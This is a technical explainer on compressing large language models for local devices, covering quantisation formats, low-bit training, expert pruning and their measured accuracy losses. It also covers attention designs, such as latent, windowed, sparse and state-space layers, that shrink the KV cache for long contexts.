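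A cache of recently used experts helps if consecutive tokens are often routed to the same ones. But the computer can't reliably fetch experts in advance, because the router chooses them only when the token reaches their layer. Load balancing makes the cache less useful because it trains the router to spread tokens evenly over all the experts. Alfarizy and colleagues suggest routers that take into account which experts are already in memory, though they haven't built one.

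If a model is only a few times too large for memory, it is usually better to shrink the experts until they all fit. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, but one version takes up only 80.8 GB because it stores the routed experts in about two bits per weight.

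## Quantisation: how few bits a weight needs

Quantisation means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits. Most developers train in 16 bits, usually in a format called BF16. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model to a little over a quarter of its size, so a device serving one user reads far fewer bytes per token. It also introduces a rounding error in nearly every weight. Most models lose little quality down to about 4 bits, but the losses grow quickly below 3 bits.

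### Rounding a block of numbers

A quantised format has a short list of permitted values and a scale, a number that stretches the list to fit the data. A program divides each weight by the scale, rounds the result to the nearest permitted value and stores a code for that value. When the model runs, the chip multiplies the value by the scale to get an approximate weight back.

The INT4 format stores weights as whole numbers, here from −7 to 7. Suppose the largest of six weights in a block has a magnitude of 0.70. Dividing by a scale of 0.1 turns it into 7, so the block uses the whole range. If the last weight were an outlier of 7.00 instead of 0.66, the scale would have to be 1, ten times as large.

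| Weight | Code at scale 0.1 | Restored weight | Code at scale 1.0 (with outlier) | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.70 | −7 | −0.7 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.46 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.21 | −2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.66, or 7.00 as the outlier | 7 | 0.7 | 7 | 7 |

The first five weights are the same in both cases, but their average error rises twentyfold, from 0.014 to 0.28, and four of them become zero.

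Outliers are common in language models, particularly among the activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes from the text. If a matrix of millions of weights shared one scale, a single outlier could make all the other weights less precise. Most 4-bit formats therefore give each short block of numbers its own scale, so an outlier affects only its own block. An 8-bit scale for every 32 numbers adds a quarter of a bit of storage per number.

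Spacing the permitted values unevenly also helps. The FP4 format has the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives, which are closer together near zero. In the example with the outlier, FP4 cuts the average error on the five ordinary weights from 0.28 to 0.17. Without the outlier, its average error is 0.017, slightly worse than INT4's.

| Format | Permitted values | Numbers per scale | Bits per number, with scales |
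|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | about 255, evenly spaced | varies, often a whole row | slightly over 8 |
| FP8 | about 250, denser near zero | varies, often 128 or more | slightly over 8 |
| INT4 | 15 or 16, evenly spaced | usually 32 to 128 | 4.1 to 4.5 |
| MXFP4 | the 15 FP4 values | 32 | 4.25 |
| NVFP4 | the 15 FP4 values | 16 | 4.5 |

MXFP4 is an industry standard, and NVFP4 is Nvidia's own variant. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) explains why the variant is more accurate. An MXFP4 scale has to be a power of two. If the largest number in a block is 7, the ideal scale is 7 ÷ 6, or 1.17, but it has to be rounded up to 2. Dividing 7 by 2 gives 3.5, so the permitted value 6 goes unused. NVFP4 stores its scales in FP8, so the scale can be 1.125 or 1.25. Its blocks are also shorter, so an outlier affects fewer neighbouring numbers. FP8 covers a narrower range than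 powers of two do, so NVFP4 adds one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix, which takes up almost no space.

### Weights alone, or weights and activations

The simplest approach quantises the weights and leaves the activations in 16 bits. The chip reads 4-bit weights from memory, expands them to 16 bits next to the arithmetic units and multiplies as before. This saves memory and bandwidth, so it speeds up decoding for a single user. It does little to speed up long prompts or very large batches, where arithmetic is the limit.

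If the activations are also 4-bit, recent chips can multiply them by the weights directly. According to Nvidia, its GB200 chips multiply FP4 numbers four times as fast as BF16 numbers, and its GB300 chips six times as fast.

Lee, Lee and Alistarh (2026), in *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, measured how quantising weights and activations affects speed in a data centre. They served Kimi-K2.5, Moonshot's trillion-parameter model, to 500 simultaneous requests on eight B200 GPUs. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the machine produced 2,108 tokens per second. With NVFP4 for both, it produced about 7,600. Shrinking the weights to 2 bits while keeping 16-bit activations gave only 3,811, although that version was the smallest of the three. Some of the difference probably comes from how well each piece of software is tuned. Somebody sending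 one request at a time to a laptop should not expect a similar speedup.

DeepSeek's V4 models use FP4 for expert weights and FP8 for activations. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), current chips multiply FP4 numbers by FP8 numbers no faster than they multiply two FP8 numbers, so for now FP4 saves memory and bandwidth but doesn't speed up the arithmetic. Future chips could in theory do this mixed multiplication a third more efficiently.

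Activations are also harder to quantise well. The weights are fixed, so a developer can spend hours finding good scales for them, but the chip has to quantise activations while the user waits. For the 4-bit version of *Nemotron 3 Super*, Nvidia searched for the weight scales that gave the smallest squared error, but set each activation scale from the largest number in its block.

### After training, during fine-tuning or from the start

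Quantisation takes the least compute when it is done after training. GPTQ, which Frantar and colleagues introduced in 2022, rounds a layer's weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the error. It needs only a few sample texts, and it could reduce a 175-billion-parameter model to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four hours on one GPU. AWQ, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2023, is based on the observation that the small share of weights that multiply large activations matters far more than the rest. It enlarges these weights before rounding, so that they lose less precision, and shrinks the matching activations to compensate.

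Current methods also choose a precision for each part of the model. For Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia's software estimated how sensitive each matrix was to rounding, then assigned precisions within an average budget of 4.75 bits per weight. The routed experts all got NVFP4, while the attention layers mostly kept 8 or 16 bits. The process took under two hours on eight GPUs, and the quantised model kept a median of 99.8% of the 16-bit model's accuracy. Developers now often release quantised versions themselves. For example, Nvidia published the models described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) in both BF16 and NVFP4.

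Quantisation-aware training goes further by letting the model adapt to the rounding. DeepSeek did this for V4 in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. The training program keeps a precise 32-bit copy of every expert weight. On each pass it rounds the copy to FP4 and computes the answer with the rounded weights. It then corrects the 32-bit copy as if the rounding had not happened, because rounding has no useful slope for training to follow. Over many steps the weights settle where rounding does little harm. When the model generated practice answers, DeepSeek ran it with the true FP4 weights, as users would. Moonshot likewise releases Kimi-K2.5 in INT4, and OpenAI released gpt-oss with its experts in MXFP4.

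For these models the 4-bit file is the original, so a person who downloads it gets the version the developer tested, with no further loss from quantisation.

### Training in 8 bits and in 4

Using low precision throughout training saves computation in a model's most expensive phase. DeepSeek-V3 was an early large model trained this way. Most of its matrix multiplications ran in FP8, with a separate scale for each group of 128 activations and each 128 × 128 block of weights. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from BF16 training.

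Four bits took more care. For *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens twice, once in FP8 and once in NVFP4. The NVFP4 run needed several precautions:

- About 16% of the main matrices, mostly near the end of the network, stayed in BF16. With every one of them in FP4, training diverged, meaning that the loss stopped falling and shot up.
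- A rotation called a random Hadamard transform spread outliers over their neighbours. It turns the block 8, 0, 0, 0 into 4, 4, 4, 4, for example, which fits a small range much better. If the program rotates both inputs of a multiplication in the same way, the product doesn't change.
- Gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights, got stochastic rounding. Ordinary rounding turns 2.25 into 2 every time. Stochastic rounding turns it into 3 one time in four, so the errors average out over many steps.
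- Weights shared scales in square blocks, so that the forward and backward passes used the same rounded values.

The validation loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 run's for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. Both models scored 62.6% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. The coding average fell from 59.5 to 56.7, which Nvidia suspects is noise. That is plausible, since the 4-bit model scored over three points higher than the 8-bit one on several other tests, and coarser rounding is unlikely to cause such gains.

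Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, tried to improve Nvidia's recipe on a dense 8-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter MoE, each trained on a trillion tokens. Their best version ended within 1.2% of BF16 on the dense model and 0.81% on the MoE, improving on Nvidia's recipe by 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points. The last 15% of layers still had to be kept in BF16. Without this, the dense model appeared to train normally for 300 billion tokens and then diverged. The ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often led at first. Short experiments with low-precision training are therefore poor evidence for what will happen in a long run.

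The protected layers also reduce the speed gain. If 15% of the multiplication stays in BF16 and the rest runs four times as fast, the total speed-up on a GB200 is about 2.8 times rather than 4. Using FP8 throughout would double the speed, so the gain over FP8 is roughly 40%, before counting attention and communication between chips, which FP4 does not speed up.

In 2026 Nvidia used its 4-bit training recipe on much larger models. It trained Nemotron 3 Super, with 120 billion parameters, on 25 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), with 550 billion, on 20 trillion. A second full run of Ultra in BF16 would have been very expensive, so Nvidia copied the model at three points in training, trained the copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens and compared it with the main run. The gap was below 0.4% on average. This method may understate the effect of 4-bit training, because the copies had already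 been trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits. The smallest gap, 0.03%, came while training was diverging in both versions, so it isn't evidence that 4-bit training closely matches BF16. Switching to BF16 did not stop the divergence, which showed that 4-bit arithmetic was not the only possible cause.

By the end of Nemotron 3 Super's training, 7% of its weights were getting corrections of exactly zero. Nvidia traced the same effect in a smaller model to numbers too small for NVFP4 to represent. When Nvidia switched a copy of Super to 8 bits late in training, the loss improved, but no task score showed a lasting gain. In this case at least, the higher loss from 4-bit training seems to have made no practical difference.

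Training in 4 bits doesn't by itself produce a small file, because the optimiser still keeps its main copy of the weights in 32 bits. Nvidia quantised both finished Nemotron 3 models in a separate step.

### Below four bits

A weight with only three permitted values, −1, 0 and 1, carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. Multiplying an input by such a weight only requires adding, subtracting or skipping the input. In *The Era of 1-bit LLMs*, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained such models, called BitNet b1.58, from scratch. At 3 billion parameters, the model matched a 16-bit model of the same size and training data while using 3.55 times less GPU memory. The training runs used only 100 billion tokens, though.

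In 2025 Microsoft trained a stronger version, BitNet b1.58 2B4T, with 2 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. Its weights need about 0.4 GB, not counting the table that turns tokens into vectors. It averaged 54.2 on Microsoft's set of tests, compared with 55.2 for the 16-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B, which needs 2.6 GB. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had already released a 1.58-bit version of its 10-billion-parameter Falcon3 model in December 2024, but even that is much smaller than a frontier model. Ternary weights would save DeepSeek, Moonshot and Nvidia a lot of memory, but all three chose about 4 bits for the experts of their large models. This may be because current accelerators have no circuits for ternary arithmetic, or because quality suffers in long training runs. The published evidence can't separate the two explanations.

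Most people who go below 4 bits start from a model that has already been trained. The best-known example is the compressed version of DeepSeek V4 Flash by the programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, known as antirez, which made a 284-billion-parameter model fit on a laptop. The official release is 156 GB. The compressed file is 86.7 GB, according to *DeepSeek V4 Flash DS4 GGUF*. The usual figure of about 81 is in binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger.

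The recipe gives the routed experts, 96% of the model, a little over 2 bits per weight and keeps the attention layers, shared experts and output layer at 8. Two of the three matrices in each expert use a format that stores weights in groups of eight. It records each group as its signs plus a reference to one of 256 preset patterns, which cover combinations of values that occur often. The routed experts can be quantised most coarsely because each token uses only 6 of the 256 experts, whereas an error in the attention layers would affect every token.

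Antirez writes that the result "works extremely well". Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4*, a guide from a company that makes competing files, is less favourable. It reports that perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, rose from 4.53 for the official weights to 6.08 for the 2-bit file. The most likely next token was the same for both 78% of the time. In another test, which *deepseek v4 gguf* reports, the file's first token matched that of the official model's answer in 63 cases out of 100. A different token is not necessarily an error, because a sentence can often continue well in several ways. But a perplexity increase of a third is large, and would cancel much of the improvement from one generation of models to the next.

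AtomicChat's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 GGUF* compares thirteen sizes of the July version of the same model, so readers can see at which size quality starts to drop.

| Bits per expert weight | File (GB) | Perplexity | Same top token as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.25 (original) | 162.1 | 4.53 | 100% |
| 4.25, other parts compressed | 154.5 | 4.54 | 87% |
| 3.20 | 118.2 | 4.67 | 85% |
| 2.79 | 104.0 | 4.88 | 84% |
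| 2.25 | 85.1 | 5.49 | 79% |
| 1.81 | 70.2 | 6.38 | 75% |

Going from 4.25 bits to 3.2 raises perplexity by 3%, and going from there to 2.25 raises it by another 18%. The last column is less useful than it looks, because even compressing a few per cent of the model, with the experts untouched, changes the top token 13% of the time, whereas Unsloth measured 4% for a similar file. AtomicChat also found that the same file gave perplexities 4% to 5% apart on a gaming GPU and an H100, which handle FP4 differently. Figures from different testers are therefore not comparable, but the shape of the curve within one table should be reliable.

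AtomicChat argues that a model trained at 4 bits degrades more when quantised below 3 bits than a model trained at 16, because it has no spare precision. This makes sense, but the table has no model trained at 16 bits for comparison.

### Dropping weights as well as bits

With MoESQ, Lee and colleagues try to get below 3 bits per weight using only formats that the hardware can multiply directly. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can skip zeros if, in every eight weights, two of the four neighbouring pairs are zero. MoESQ chooses which pairs to keep and how to round them in a single optimisation, so that each choice accounts for the other. It measures the error in an expert's output and counts it more for tokens where the router relies heavily on that expert.

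Storing half the weights at 4 bits takes 2 bits per original weight. Recording which pairs survived takes another 0.5, and one 8-bit scale for every 32 original weights takes 0.25, for a total of 2.75. At that level, Kimi-K2.5 kept 96.1% of its average score on six general tests, compared with 99.4% under plain NVFP4. MoESQ served 18% more tokens per second than plain NVFP4, so in a data centre the operator gives up about three points of accuracy for a modest gain in speed and a large saving in memory. At 2.75 bits, the experts alone would still take up more than 300 GB, which is too much for a laptop.

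Smaller models lost more. The same method kept 93.7% on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model and 89.3% on a 30-billion-parameter one.

REAP, an even cruder method from Lasby and colleagues, did better on the same six tests. It deletes half of the experts and keeps the others at INT4, which comes to 2.25 bits per original weight. It kept 98.0% of the average score, compared with 94.2% for a method that rounds every expert to 2 bits. This suggests that the general tests cover only part of what such a model has learned. Scores would hardly change if the deleted experts had handled, say, a rarely tested language, so the result is weak evidence that deleting experts is harmless.

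### Heavily trained models are harder to compress

Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted a formula to the damage that quantisation after training does. They used 465 training runs, with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens:

added loss = C × (tokensᵃ ÷ parametersᵇ) × e^(−bits ÷ c)

C, a, b and c are positive constants. Since a and b are similar, the damage depends mainly on training tokens per parameter. Removing a bit multiplies the damage by a fixed factor. One explanation is that longer training packs more information into each weight, so rounding destroys more. Further training improves the original model by less and less while the damage keeps growing, so at some point extra training makes the quantised model worse.

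If the formula holds at scale, quantisation will harm small local models more than large ones, because developers train small models on more tokens per parameter. Nvidia trained the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano on 25 trillion tokens, or about 830 per parameter, compared with 36 for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The formula comes from dense models, so it is unclear whether to count total or active parameters, but Nano's ratio is far higher either way. Small models also lost more under MoESQ, as the formula predicts, but the three models differ in too many ways to prove it.

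In *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in more than 1,500 quantised checkpoints. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues (2025) dispute the cause. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, they tracked quantisation error through the training of open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The error rose mainly when developers lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction to the weights, towards the end of a run. This was largely regardless of how many tokens the model had already been trained on. In their own smaller experiments, changing the training settings made models easier to quantise, so if they are right, much of the damage is avoidable.

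The formula also applies only to rounding a finished model. A developer can avoid the loss it predicts at 4 bits by training the model to work at that precision, as DeepSeek did after 32 trillion tokens. The formula still applies when users then compress the file from 4 bits to 2.

### Damage that averages hide

A good average over many tests can hide a large drop in one ability. In Lee and colleagues' tests, plain NVFP4 kept 98.4% of the 397-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score. But nearly all of the loss came from GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic, where the score dropped from 85.1 to 78.9. Scores on the other five tests fell by a third of a point on average.

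Quantisation harms difficult reasoning more than general knowledge. The MoESQ version of Kimi-K2.5 scored 96.3 on MATH500, a fairly easy test for such a model, compared with 96.4 for the original. But its score fell from 95.7 to 84.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, and from 89.5 to 76.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A long chain of reasoning has more steps at which a small error can lead to a wrong answer. Some of the worse compression methods made the model loop until it ran out of tokens. With one of them, this happened in 88% of AIME attempts.

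Milder quantisation does much less harm. Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* that reasoning models lost almost no performance with 8-bit weights and activations, or with 4-bit weights alone. Using fewer bits was risky, especially for small models and hard problems.

Quantising to 4 bits can also hurt performance on long texts. Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested five models with five common methods in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* Performance fell by about 0.8% on average at 8 bits, but by up to 59% on some long-input tasks at 4 bits. The drop depended heavily on the model. One 4-bit method lowered Llama 3.1 70B's performance by 32% on a task where Qwen2.5 72B's barely changed. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong et al., 2025) reports that 4-bit models used as AI agents lost only 1% to 3% on planning and tool use but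 10% to 15% on realistic applications.

These studies used general-purpose methods on models whose developers had not planned for 4 bits. Nemotron 3 Super, with its more sensitive layers protected, did considerably better in Nvidia's own tests:

| Test | 16-bit | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench (repairing software) | 60.5 | 59.9 |
| Terminal Bench, hard tasks (using a command line) | 25.8 | 24.5 |
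| Multi-Challenge (long conversations) | 55.2 | 52.8 |
| RULER (finding information in a million tokens) | 91.6 | 91.6 |

It lost nothing on the very long text and about a point on the agent tasks, which is close to the noise in such tests. The 2.4-point drop in long conversations may be real.

Accuracy can also stay the same while the model becomes slower to use. Nemotron 3 Super has layers that keep a running summary of the text and update it at every token. When Nvidia stored this summary in 16 bits instead of 32 in an early version of the model, the model's score on a programming test did not fall, but its answers became up to 40% longer. Errors in the summary build up from one token to the next. Stochastic rounding removed nearly all of the extra length. Accuracy scores alone could miss the same problem in quantised KV caches.

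### More parameters or more bits

A device with a fixed amount of memory can hold a large model with few bits per weight or a smaller model with more. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *The case for 4-bit precision*, compared these options in more than 35,000 experiments. For a given amount of memory, 4 bits was almost always best. A 4-bit model beat an 8-bit model with half as many parameters, but going down to 3 bits to fit more parameters usually gave worse results. Their models were trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than today's, so the best precision for rounding a finished model may now be a little higher, though better quantisation methods and quantisation-aware training lower it. Many developers choose about 4 bits, which suggests that the rule still roughly holds.

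*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* compares two models that a 128 GB laptop could run in May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash at about 2 bits and the much smaller Qwen3.6 27B at 4 bits. The full versions that companies host score 47 and 46 on the article's index of ability. By the article's estimate, 4-bit rounding lowers the scores of dense models by one to three points, and the 2-bit recipe lowers them slightly more. Given the perplexity figures, the 2-bit loss could easily be larger than that. DeepSeek's one-point lead has therefore probably disappeared on the laptop, where Qwen could even run at 16 bits, without rounding, in 54 GB.

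The DeepSeek model should be faster. By a rough count, it reads 9 GB per token, mostly in the 8-bit parts, compared with 15 GB for Qwen, so its ceiling on an M5 Max is about 68 tokens per second instead of 41. Models also improve without getting bigger. According to Unsloth, DeepSeek's July update of V4 Flash raised its score on Terminal Bench 2.1 from 61.8 to 82.7 with the same number of parameters. The new score is again for the full model, but a gain of about 21 points leaves much more room for losses from quantisation than a single point does. Anyone who wants the update on a 128 GB machine would do better with the 104 GB file than with a 2-bit one, if that leaves enough memory for the texts they work on.

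## Attention designs that reduce the memory long texts need

The memory a text needs depends on the model's attention layers, which store numbers for every token. In older designs, these numbers can take up more memory than the weights. The most memory-efficient models of 2026 store less than a hundredth as much per token.

### What attention stores

An attention layer turns each token into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. For a new token, the layer multiplies the token's query by each earlier token's key to get a score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one, then uses them to take a weighted average of the earlier tokens' values. Each layer has several units, called heads, that do this in parallel. In the original design, every head has its own queries, keys and values.

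The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, because a token depends only on the text before it. These are the results that the KV cache holds, and its size follows from the model's dimensions:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

*Memory bandwidth and latency for KV load* (2025) gives Llama 3.1 405B 126 layers, each with 8 key-value heads. For each token, every head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, that takes 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes, or about 516 KB, per token. A text of 128,000 tokens, the length of a long novel, needs 66 GB, about a third of the roughly 200 GB that the model's weights take up at 4 bits.

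Smaller models need more cache memory relative to the size of their weights. *The Dynamic World of LLM Runtime Memory* (2026) uses the same formula to get 327,680 bytes per token for Llama 3.1 70B. At 128,000 tokens, the cache takes 42 GB, slightly more than the model's 4-bit weights. Qwen3 8B, a small dense model, needs 147,456 bytes per token, so its cache outgrows its 4-bit weights at about 30,000 tokens.

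*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares the team's own model, DeepSeek-V3, with Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters but needs only 70 KB of memory per token, so a text of 128,000 tokens takes up 9 GB, compared with 66 GB for Llama.

### Sharing and compressing keys and values

Llama already uses a common remedy, grouped-query attention. It has 128 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so 16 query heads share each set of keys and values. If every query head had its own set, the keys and values for the 128,000-token text would take about a terabyte of memory. Each head still has its own queries, but it matches them against the same keys as the other heads in its group. Ainslie and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2023, found its quality close to that of the original design. Using only one key-value head saves more memory but lowers quality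 more.

DeepSeek-V3 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA). For each token, a layer stores one compressed vector of 512 numbers, from which every head can rebuild its own keys and values with learned matrices. The layer stores another 64 numbers to encode the token's position, for a total of 576, compared with 2,048 in Llama. With 61 layers and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 70,272 bytes.

MLA discards whatever doesn't fit into the 512 numbers, but the model learns during training what to keep. When DeepSeek introduced the method in 2024, it reported slightly better results than with separate keys and values for every head. However, MLA requires more arithmetic. Software usually avoids rebuilding the keys and values at every step by having each head work directly on the compressed vectors, which are over four times as long as an ordinary key. This tradeoff suits a laptop with one user,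 because decode leaves most of the arithmetic units idle.

### Sliding windows

A sliding-window layer attends only to the most recent tokens, for example the last 1,024, and deletes everything older, so its cache stops growing once the window is full. Older information can still arrive indirectly, because each layer passes on what the layer below collected from its own window. With 40 layers and a window of 128 tokens, a model could in theory reach back about 5,000 tokens. The real reach is much shorter, according to earlier research cited in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026). Zhao and colleagues warn that windows weaken reasoning over long texts.

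Developers therefore combine windowed layers with a few that attend to the whole text. Google's Gemma 4 31B has 50 windowed layers and 10 global ones. *kv cache calculations*, part of Raschka's gallery of model designs, puts the cache at 870 KB per token if every layer kept the whole text, or 111 GB for 128,000 tokens. The global layers account for only 51 KB of the 870 KB because they have fewer key-value heads and their keys and values share some storage. The other layers keep only the last 1,024 tokens, which reduces the total to 7.4 GB.

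### Learned sparse attention

A model can also keep the whole text but read only the relevant parts. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a small extra component, the indexer, which stores a short key for every token. The indexer scores all these keys against the new token and picks the highest-scoring tokens. Attention then reads the full entries for only those tokens. Skipped tokens stay in memory, so the indexer can pick them at the next step. But if it misses a passage that matters, the layer's output at that step won't use it.

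Selection by itself reduces how much of the cache a model reads but doesn't shrink the cache. The indexer's keys enlarge DeepSeek-V3.2's cache from 70 KB to 86 KB per token at 16 bits. Mistral Large 4 stores 83 KB per token, or 10.6 GB for 128,000 tokens, and selects 2,048 of those tokens at a time. To generate one token at that length, it reads 1.4 GB of indexer keys and less than 0.2 GB of full entries. Without selection, it would read about 9 GB.

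DeepSeek V4 saves space too, because it merges neighbouring tokens before it stores them. *DeepSeek-V4* describes two kinds of layer, which alternate through most of the network:

- Compressed sparse attention turns every four tokens into one entry, a weighted average with learned weights. An indexer then selects 512 entries in V4 Flash, or 1,024 in V4 Pro.
- Heavily compressed attention turns every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. Even a million tokens make fewer than 8,000 of them.

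Averaging blurs the exact wording, so every layer also keeps the last 128 tokens unmerged. For older text, the model has only the averages.

V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released in September, also shares caches between layers, so 38 of its 40 layers need only four long-range caches in total. Most of these layers also reuse another layer's selection of tokens, which saves indexing work. The upper half of the network gets its long-range cache from the output of the 20th layer, so most prompt tokens pass through only the lower half. This nearly halves the arithmetic in prefill.

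### Layers with a fixed-size state

Mamba-2 and linear-attention layers don't keep a list of past tokens. They keep a table of numbers, called the state, and update it at every token. In simplified form:

new state = decay × old state + value × key

output = new state × query

Here value × key is a table with one number for each pair of entries in the two vectors, and decay is a number between 0 and 1 that makes old content fade. If a query resembles an earlier key, the output resembles that key's value, mixed with traces of other tokens. The state is the same size after a million tokens as after ten, so neither memory nor time per token grows with the text. But a fixed-size table can't hold unlimited detail, so these layers are weak at recalling an exact name or figure from much earlier in the text.

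For this reason developers usually keep some ordinary attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Super* calls them "anchors" because they can look up any token in the text. Each anchor has only two key-value heads and adds 1,024 bytes of cache per token at 16 bits. A Mamba-2 layer in the same model has a fixed state of about a million numbers, which takes 4 MB at 32 bits. An anchor's cache reaches that size at about 4,100 tokens, so the Mamba-2 layer saves memory only on longer texts. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next keeps full attention in 12 of its 48 layers and needs 25 KB of cache per token.

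### Quantised caches

Quantising the cache to 8 bits halves its size, and quantising it to 4 bits reduces it to a little over a quarter of the original. Zhao and colleagues describe the effect on quality as minimal but give no measurements. DeepSeek V4 stores most of the numbers in each cache entry at 8 bits each and keeps the 64 that encode position at 16 bits.

V4.1-Flash reduces the numbers in its cache to 4 bits each. Including scales, each entry uses 288 bytes for 512 attention numbers and 68 bytes for 128 indexer numbers, a total of 356 bytes. Three of the four shared caches store one entry for every two tokens, and the other stores one per token. Together they store 2.5 entries per token, which take up the 890 bytes that DeepSeek reports.

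DeepSeek trained the model to work with the rounded cache and calls the loss marginal. It left the sliding windows at 8 bits because they were more sensitive to rounding. Rounding the cache is riskier for a model that wasn't trained for it, especially at 4 bits.

The table compares the designs at 16 bits and leaves out states and windows, except for Gemma's. DeepSeek's own formats reduce memory use to roughly 3.5 KB per token for V4 Flash and 0.89 KB for V4.1-Flash.

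| Model | Design | KB per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | grouped-query attention | 516 | 66 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | grouped-query attention | 328 | 42 GB |
| Qwen3 8B | grouped-query attention | 147 | 19 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | latent attention | 70 | 9.0 GB |
| Gemma 4 31B | windows in 50 of 60 layers | 51, plus windows | 7.4 GB |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | fixed state in 36 of 48 layers | 25 | 3.1 GB |
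| DeepSeek V4 Flash | merging and selection | 6.9 | 0.9 GB |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | merging, selection and sharing between layers | 3.2 | 0.4 GB |

### Speed and accuracy on long texts

DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4 Pro needs 10% of V3.2's cache and 27% of its arithmetic per token. V4 Flash needs 7% of the cache and 10% of the arithmetic. DeepSeek calculated these figures from the design rather than from timed runs.

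DeepSeek tested both models on texts of that length. On MRCR, which tests whether a model can retrieve the right passage from a long context, V4 Pro scored 83.5 and V4 Flash 78.7, between Claude Opus 4.6 (92.9) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (76.3). On CorpusQA, which is closer to real use, they scored 62.0 and 60.5, again between Claude (71.7) and Gemini (53.8). Retrieval was stable up to about 128,000 tokens and declined beyond that. The scores depend heavily on reasoning before answering. Without it, V4 Flash scored only 37.5 on MRCR and 15.5 on CorpusQA.

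A cache of a few kilobytes per token is enough for useful work on a million tokens, but it is harder to tell how much the compression reduces accuracy. Before post-training, V4 Flash scored 44.7 on LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long texts, and V3.2 scored 40.2 with a far larger cache, though better training data may account for the improvement. V4.1-Flash has nearly twice as many parameters as V4 Flash but scored only 45.2, while V4 Pro scored 51.5. V4.1-Flash matched or beat V4 Pro on several tests of knowledge and programming, so its smaller cache may explain its lower score on long texts. But V4 Pro is also three times as large, which could explain the gap equally well. DeepSeek warns that selection errors could still hurt the model in cases the company hasn't tested.

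For Nemotron 3 Super there are measured speeds. Nvidia's figures of up to 2.2 and 7.5 times the throughput of its competitors come from prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 64,000, a setting that favours a model whose cache grows slowly. The accuracy results cover much longer texts:

| Test | Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen3.5-122B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 256,000 tokens | 96.8 | 96.7 | 52.3 |
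| RULER, 512,000 tokens | 95.2 | 96.0 | 46.7 |
| RULER, 1 million tokens | 91.6 | 91.3 | 22.3 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 58.3 | 66.9 | 51.0 |

Nemotron and Qwen3.5 are both hybrids with mostly fixed-size states, and both can find information in a million tokens over 90% of the time. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b for about 131,000 tokens, so its RULER scores are not a fair test of its attention design. On AA-LCR, Nemotron scores more than eight points below Qwen3.5, but fixed-size states alone can't explain the gap because both models use them.

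Training probably matters a great deal. Nemotron scored 71.0 on the million-token RULER test before post-training and 91.6 after, with the same architecture. Nvidia ran the two tests with different software, but that is unlikely to account for a 20-point difference.

### Agents on local devices

An agent's context grows quickly because it contains instructions, files, the output of every command and often the model's own reasoning. DeepSeek V4 keeps all its earlier reasoning in the context when using tools. In coding tests, DeepSeek allowed it up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens. When DeepSeek raised the limit to a million tokens in V4.1-Flash's training, scores on very long tasks kept improving. An agent can therefore do less on a device that can hold only a short context.

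Small caches also let data centres serve more people per chip. Data centres can spread caches over many chips and move idle caches to drives, where DeepSeek keeps them for at least 72 hours. On a laptop, the cache has to fit into the memory the weights leave free, so its size can determine whether a task is possible. Eight agents with 128,000 tokens each would need 336 GB of cache with Llama 3.1 70B, but under 4 GB with DeepSeek V4 Flash in its own formats. A million tokens would take about 3.5 GB, so the 104 GB version of V4 Flash should leave enough room for long texts on a 128 GB machine.

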